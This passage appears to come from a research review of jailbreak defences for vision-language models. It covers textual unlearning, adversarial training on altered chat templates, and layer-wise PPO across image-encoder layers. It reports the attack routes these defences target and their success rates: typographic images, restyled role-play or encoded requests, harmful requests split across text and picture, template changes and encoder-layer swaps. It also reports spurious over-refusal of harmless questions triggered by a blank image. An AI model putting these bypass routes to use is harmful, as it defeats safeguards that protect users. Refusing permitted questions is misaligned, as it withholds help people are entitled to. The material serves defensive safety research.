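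The same rerun tested fine-tuning on text alone, a comparison missing from the Riverside experiment's main results. Fine-tuning made the model about as safe as unlearning did on these benchmarks and kept most of its abilities. Much of the benefit that Chakraborty and colleagues found may therefore come from good text data, whether or not the model is also trained away from harmful answers.

### Transfer in both directions

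The July 2026 study *One Modality to Forget Them All* used the same kinds of loss, weighted the same way, on three models that connect images to text differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projection layer, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 learned tokens, and IDEFICS feeds image information into many layers of the language model.

To test transfer from text to images, the researchers trained the models to unlearn 1,500 text examples and then tested them on 500 FigStep images. The share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 85.6% to 0.9% on LLaVA, from 96.6% to 4.4% on InstructBLIP and from 92.6% to zero on IDEFICS. This confirms the Riverside result on two more model designs, at least for images of written requests.

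Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After unlearning 1,500 examples with images, the models answered 72 text questions on 12 dangerous subjects. The share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell from 36.1% to 13.9% for LLaVA, from 31.9% to 9.7% for IDEFICS and from 15.3% to 2.8% for InstructBLIP. A developer who can use only one type of data therefore has some reason to choose text.

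The study also supports training only the language model. When the researchers changed only LLaVA's vision encoder, 59.9% of answers to image attacks contained no refusal phrase, compared with 64.1% for the original model. The rate fell to 41.3% when they changed only the projection layer, and to 0.3% when they changed only the language model.

### Restyled images and other tests of durability

The strong transfer from text to images weakened when the style of the requests changed. The researchers gave the text-unlearned models 90 new images of written requests in 11 styles, including role play, foreign languages and simple encodings. Between 57.7% and 69.2% of the answers contained no refusal phrase. Llama Guard classified 16.3% of LLaVA's answers as harmful, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's.

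*One Modality to Forget Them All* presents the higher range as harmful behavior that the images recovered. That range is probably too high, since repeating the question or producing nonsense also counts as failing to refuse. The Llama Guard figures are probably too low, because the classifier missed 74% of the harmful answers from unlearned models in a comparison with human ratings. The study also gives no results for these images before unlearning, so the share of harmful behavior that came back is unknown.

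Measurements inside LLaVA suggest why the protection might be shallow. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of harmful images before and after textual unlearning and got a score of 0.95, where 1 means no change. The model was processing the images much as before, even though it had almost stopped answering FigStep requests. The researchers conclude that unlearning changed what the model tends to write without erasing its knowledge.

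CrossInf, a proposed remedy, estimates which parts of the language model most affect transfer between input types and applies unlearning only to those. With it, Llama Guard flagged no harmful answers to the restyled images on any of the three models. But even at the best setting, 47.1% of LLaVA's answers lacked a refusal phrase, and results varied erratically with the share of the model trained. Training 10% of the parts left 98.1% of IDEFICS's answers without a refusal phrase, while training 50% left 3.8%.

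The restyled images were a fixed set that required no optimization, so a determined attacker could do more. Chakraborty and colleagues report no attack optimized against the unlearned model, either in the main text or in the preprint's appendices. In their limitations section, they leave open whether unlearning withstands images altered by optimization. The altered images in *Jailbreak in Pieces* do not settle this, because they were tuned to the vision encoder before any unlearning took place. The low success rates above therefore describe attackers who do not adapt to the defense. Shayegani and other co-authors later found a related weakness. Defenses trained on one chat template, the fixed markers that show who is speaking, may fail on others.

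Research on deleting private or sensitive facts also gives reason for caution. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that a model may keep knowledge in visual form after text-only unlearning. In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil and colleagues (2024) deleted specific information from models and then attacked them. Even with the best defense, 15.7% of the multimodal attacks recovered the information. That figure does not carry over directly to harmful answers, because deleting a fact is a different task from refusing a type of request.

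Retraining is a separate threat, especially for open models like LLaVA, whose weights anyone can download and train. If unlearning leaves the knowledge in place, a little further training might bring the harmful answers back. Neither the Riverside experiment nor *One Modality to Forget Them All* measured how much training that would take.

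## Adversarial training and alignment across image-encoder layers

Adversarial training teaches the model the right response to attacked inputs, whereas unlearning targets the harmful answer. Shayegani's group first considered adversarial training as a defense against altered images but doubted it would work. They later used it against a much narrower problem, changes to the chat template, and used a related method for changes inside the vision encoder.

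### The early doubts

In an appendix to the published version of *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani and colleagues explained their doubts about adversarial training. It takes a lot of computation even for small networks, and vision-language models have billions of parameters. It had also lowered accuracy in earlier networks, and researchers knew less about its effect on language models.

The third was data, since a training set would need forbidden pictures, altered images that imitate them, many text prompts, and a safe answer for each combination. The group expected trouble collecting enough working examples because its attack does not control the model's answer.

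Their own figures suggest that making the images would take a manageable amount of computing time. Each altered image took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor, so 5,000 of them would take one processor roughly 830 to 1,250 hours. The images are tuned only to the encoder, so they would stay usable while developers trained the language model. Covering the range of possible attacks is harder, because any training set contains only a sample of them.

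### Training on a short list of formats

*Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) examines a weakness with far fewer variations. Safety training normally uses one fixed chat template, and departing from it weakens refusals even when the question stays the same.

The authors criticize earlier defenses, including supervised safety fine-tuning, training on human preferences, earlier adversarial training and the textual unlearning Shayegani had worked on, for assuming the standard template. This criticism is a prediction, because they tested altered templates only on models as released and on models they had trained themselves. An unlearned model might hold up better than they expect.

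They also looked for a cause inside the models. At each layer $l$ of the language model, they averaged the internal activations $h^{(l)}$ at the end of 500 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, h^{(l)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, h^{(l)}$$

Other researchers had found that moving activations along this direction affects whether a model refuses. Template changes that bypassed refusals moved the activations of harmful prompts the opposite way, toward the harmless average. For one combination of changes in Qwen2-VL, the shift in the middle layers was nearly as large as the distance between the two averages. The calculation used only prompts on which the change had worked, so it does not predict which attacks will succeed.

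The proposed defense applies the same eight formats to harmful and harmless prompts:

$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}}\ \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \ell_\theta(x', \text{refusal}) + \sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}}\ \sum_{x' \in A(x)} \ell_\theta(x', \text{normal answer})\right]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of eight versions of prompt $x$, and $\ell_\theta$ is the same language-model loss as in textual unlearning. The harmless half is essential because if only harmful prompts came in unusual formats, the model could learn to refuse anything in an unusual format. When both halves use every format, the format doesn't help predict the right answer, so the model has to rely on the content of the question.

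This largely avoids the data problem of 2023, because a short program can rewrite a prompt in eight formats with almost no computation and without searching for inputs that work.

### Results on three models

The researchers trained Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-3.5-vision. They took 4,994 harmful prompts from an existing safety dataset and 5,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They used 7,995 of these prompts for training and the rest for validation. They froze the vision encoder and projection layer and trained only small adapters inside the language model. They made only one pass through the data because further passes led to overfitting.

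They tested the models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, a similar collection. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 21.25% | 0.00% | 31.64% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.04% | 2.60% | 74.07% | 5.89% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 47.38% | 2.31% | 49.79% | 5.36% |

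Each figure is an average over seven formats and two judges, Llama Guard and a check for standard refusal phrases. The seven formats include the ordinary format for a prompt with an image but not the ordinary text-only format.

The average reductions are large, but some individual results are less favorable. In the ordinary text-only format, Llama Guard flagged 5.77% of Phi's AdvBench answers before training and 6.92% after. In the ordinary image format, the rate rose from 1.35% to 3.46%, or from 7 answers to 18. The check for refusal phrases showed a fall in both formats, so the two measures conflict on whether Phi became safer in normal use.

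The earlier worry about accuracy proved correct only for LLaVA, whose accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 67.88% to 63.07%, a drop the authors call minimal. Accuracy barely changed for Qwen2-VL and rose from 62.88% to 71.92% for Phi.

Shayegani and colleagues also tested whether the trained models refused too often on 520 harmless Alpaca prompts in all eight formats. Their table shows that refusals decreased in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and format, although they write that refusals decreased in most cases. LLaVA refused more often in every format, though never more than 7% of the time. In the ordinary text-only format, refusals rose from 1.92% to 5.00% for LLaVA and from 1.92% to 5.96% for Phi.

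The experiment lacks an important comparison with a model trained on the same prompts in only the standard template. LLaVA failed to refuse 55.58% of AdvBench requests even in the ordinary image format before training, and 0.38% afterwards. Much of this improvement may come from the nearly 4,000 examples of refusal rather than from the variety of formats. Qwen2-VL's results are better evidence that the variety helped, because before training it already refused over 99% of AdvBench requests in the ordinary text-only format but often failed to refuse in the unusual formats.

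### Beyond the eight formats

All the tests on trained models used the eight formats from training. The appendices add a second test picture, of flowers instead of firearms, with nearly the same results. Neither picture was in the training pool, so the protection carries over to new pictures. But no format was held out of training, so the tests don't show whether the models learned to ignore format in general or only these eight formats.

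Another appendix combines template changes with eight known jailbreak methods that alter the wording of a prompt. Most of the combinations were more effective than the original method, but the authors ran them only on models that had not received the defensive training. The paper does not show how the trained models would respond to these methods, with or without a template change. The authors also did not test an attacker who knew about the training. The group's clearest test of an attacker who knows about the defense is still its small experiment with embedding-based filters.

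The list of formats is short only because these models take few types of input. In the experiment, the image was either absent or in one of three places, and the speaker markers had two arrangements, which makes eight formats. Giving audio the same four options would make 32, and adding video would make 128, even before counting the order of inputs that share a place. Shayegani and colleagues warn that the number of arrangements grows combinatorially as models take in more types of input, and they call for more adaptive alignment methods. Training on a sample of arrangements might be enough if the model generalizes to new formats, but they did not test whether it does.

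The training also does little to address the attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces*. The researchers paired each training prompt with a random picture, harmful or harmless, so that the model would not rely on image content. That makes sense when the text states the harmful request. But when a request is split between harmless text and a harmful picture, a model that judges only the text has no reason to refuse. The paper does not test split requests. Training that covered them would need examples in which the same text gets an answer with one picture and a refusal with another.

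Users of a hosted chatbot normally cannot change its template, as the authors acknowledge. People who run open models can, but a determined attacker among them could use the original model without the protective adapters. The defense is more useful to developers whose own software departs from the standard template. The authors found the problem in such a setting, while using a model to write both sides of synthetic conversations. The user turns became manipulative without any instruction to do so, and such text could end up in another model's training data.

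### Later evidence on the form of a request

Two studies from 2026 support the premise that the form of an input affects these models, though neither tests the Riverside training. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues tested fourteen models on ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that changing the order of text and image changed the models' answers.

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied refusals directly by attaching the same blank image to every request and leaving the text unchanged. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, refusals rose by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from refusing 12% to refusing 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Refusals also rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters and no outside filter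 that could explain the increase. Padding the text to the same length as the image did not raise that model's refusals, so the longer input was not the cause.

The blank image made these models more cautious, whereas the template changes had made models less cautious. It also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, so the extra refusals had some benefit. But the effect varied with the image's color and size, which is hard to reconcile with a sensible judgment of risk.

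These results also show a weakness in the Riverside test for excessive refusals. Its Alpaca prompts are mostly neutral instructions, on which Zhang and colleagues found almost no change in three of the four commercial models. Harmless questions about drugs, violence or privacy would be a harder test. Adding such questions to the harmless half of the training set might also reduce the effect Zhang and colleagues found, but they did not try retraining.

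### Why the encoder layer matters

Unfamiliar inputs are also a concern inside the model. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a language model receives image features from a different layer of the vision encoder than the one it trained with.

A vision encoder processes an image in stages. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder with 24 layers, and its developers trained the projection layer and language model on the output of the second-to-last one. Every layer produces output of the same size, so a developer can take the features from layer $l$ instead and pass them on as usual:

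$$Y = f_\theta([W_I \cdot I_l(x^i),\; H^t])$$

Here $I_l(x^i)$ is the encoder's output at layer $l$, and the other symbols are defined as in the earlier equation for a vision-language model. Stopping at an earlier layer saves computation, and some newer designs combine several layers to improve performance.

The language model can often still write fluent answers from these features, but its safety training never included them. Bachu and colleagues argue that the combination of unfamiliar image features and harmful text falls outside the region where the model learned to refuse, which is another version of Shayegani's coverage argument. In the abstract, they also refer to an uneven distribution of harmful information across layers. The mismatch with training is a better explanation, since the pictures in their experiments were all harmless and the harmful request was in the text.

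They found the weakness in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. As with the template changes, they present it as a blind spot in safety training rather than a new jailbreak. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot cannot choose the encoder layer.

### How layer-wise PPO works

Their remedy adapts proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. Training for layer $l$ repeats three steps:

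1. The language model receives a harmful question and the layer-$l$ features of a harmless picture, and writes an answer.
2. A reward model scores the answer. It learned to do so from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 prompts with human preferences between answers.
3. An update makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and answers that scored worse less likely.

The reward for an answer $y$ includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$:

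$$R = r(x^t, y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which helps preserve normal behavior. The update minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(-K\hat{A},\; -\operatorname{clip}(K,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad K = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid W_I \cdot I_l(x^i),\, H^t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid W_I \cdot I_l(x^i),\, H^t)}$$

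where $\hat{A}$ estimates how much better the answer was than expected, and $K$ compares its probability under the current model with that under the previous one. Clipping $K$ removes the incentive to change that probability too much in one update. The only difference from ordinary PPO is that $I_l$ replaces the encoder layer the model normally uses. As in the template experiment, only adapters in the language model change.

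Bachu and colleagues support the method with an existing theorem about reinforcement learning. If $J$ is a model's expected total reward, then

$$J(p') \geq S(p') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\rho^2$$

where $p'$ is the updated model, $S(p')$ estimates its performance from the old model's behavior, $\rho$ is the largest difference between the two models' choices, $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage of one choice over the average, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. An update that raises the right-hand side above the old model's performance must improve $J$. The argument works for any encoder layer. It guarantees a better average score from the reward model, however, and a reward model can be wrong about harm. Clipped PPO also only approximates the cautious updates that the theorem requires.

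### Results by layer

Bachu and colleagues trained only LLaVA-1.5, using harmful questions from the RedTeam 2K dataset. They tested it on three sets of harmful questions paired with harmless pictures: 100 custom pairs, held-out RedTeam 2K questions, and AdvBench questions with everyday photographs. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, measured with Llama Guard.

| Encoder layers | Custom pairs | Held-out RedTeam questions | AdvBench with photographs |
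|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 75.38% → 45.15% | 53.79% → 18.40% | 83.33% → 67.89% |
| Middle (9–16) | 70.00% → 47.50% | 49.33% → 9.57% | 53.53% → 37.78% |
| Late (17–24) | 48.50% → 21.25% | 48.62% → 3.53% | 51.20% → 21.60% |
| Average | 64.62% → 37.96% | 50.58% → 10.50% | 62.68% → 42.42% |

Training helped in every group of layers, but the average attack success rate fell below 11% only on the questions most like the training data. On the other two sets, around 40% of attempts still succeeded. The custom pairs also use only ten questions, each with ten pictures, so they cover few kinds of harm.

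Human raters, who did not know which version had written each answer, found a larger drop on the custom pairs, from 50.21% to 16.74%. Before training, they judged 29.54% of early-layer attempts and 66.00% of late-layer attempts successful, the reverse of Llama Guard's ranking. Early layers often produce incomplete or incoherent answers, and Llama Guard sometimes flags meaningless output. In one reported case, it labeled a single Cyrillic letter unsafe.

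The late layers also matter more in practice, because few developers would want to use the early ones. The original LLaVA answered 24.80% of questions about photographs correctly with early-layer features, compared with 74.14% with late-layer features. Training barely changed average accuracy, which went from 48.73% to 48.23%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions also stayed low, at 4.7% before training and 4.0% after.

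On the custom pairs, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate only to 55.14%, compared with 37.96% for layer-wise PPO. Bachu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning overfits because it trains the model to reproduce particular words. They do not specify whether fine-tuning used the same encoder layers as PPO. If it used only the normal layer, the comparison is weak evidence about the two training methods. In the template experiment, ordinary supervised training worked well once it included the unusual formats.

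### Strong, partial and no improvement

The paper sorts the changes in individual answers into three groups, with an example of each. In the example of strong improvement, which used features from layer 22, the original model wrote harmful instructions and the trained model clearly refused. In the example of partial improvement, from layer 15, the trained model no longer gave advice but still agreed that the harmful goal was possible. In the example of no improvement, from layer 17, the trained model still gave step-by-step instructions much like the original's. The paper does not report how often each outcome occurred.

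Some of the answers reported as successes are also ambiguous. At layers 9 and 13, the trained model apologized and said it was not sure what the user was asking. This avoids harm but does not show that the model recognized the request as harmful.

Each round of training covers a single layer, so a developer who changes the encoder layer would have to repeat the training and the safety tests for the new one. Bachu and colleagues did not train one model to be safe across all layers, and they warn that doing so could weaken the protection at each layer and reduce the model's usefulness. They also did not test designs that combine several layers, although they cite the growing use of such designs as a reason to study the problem.
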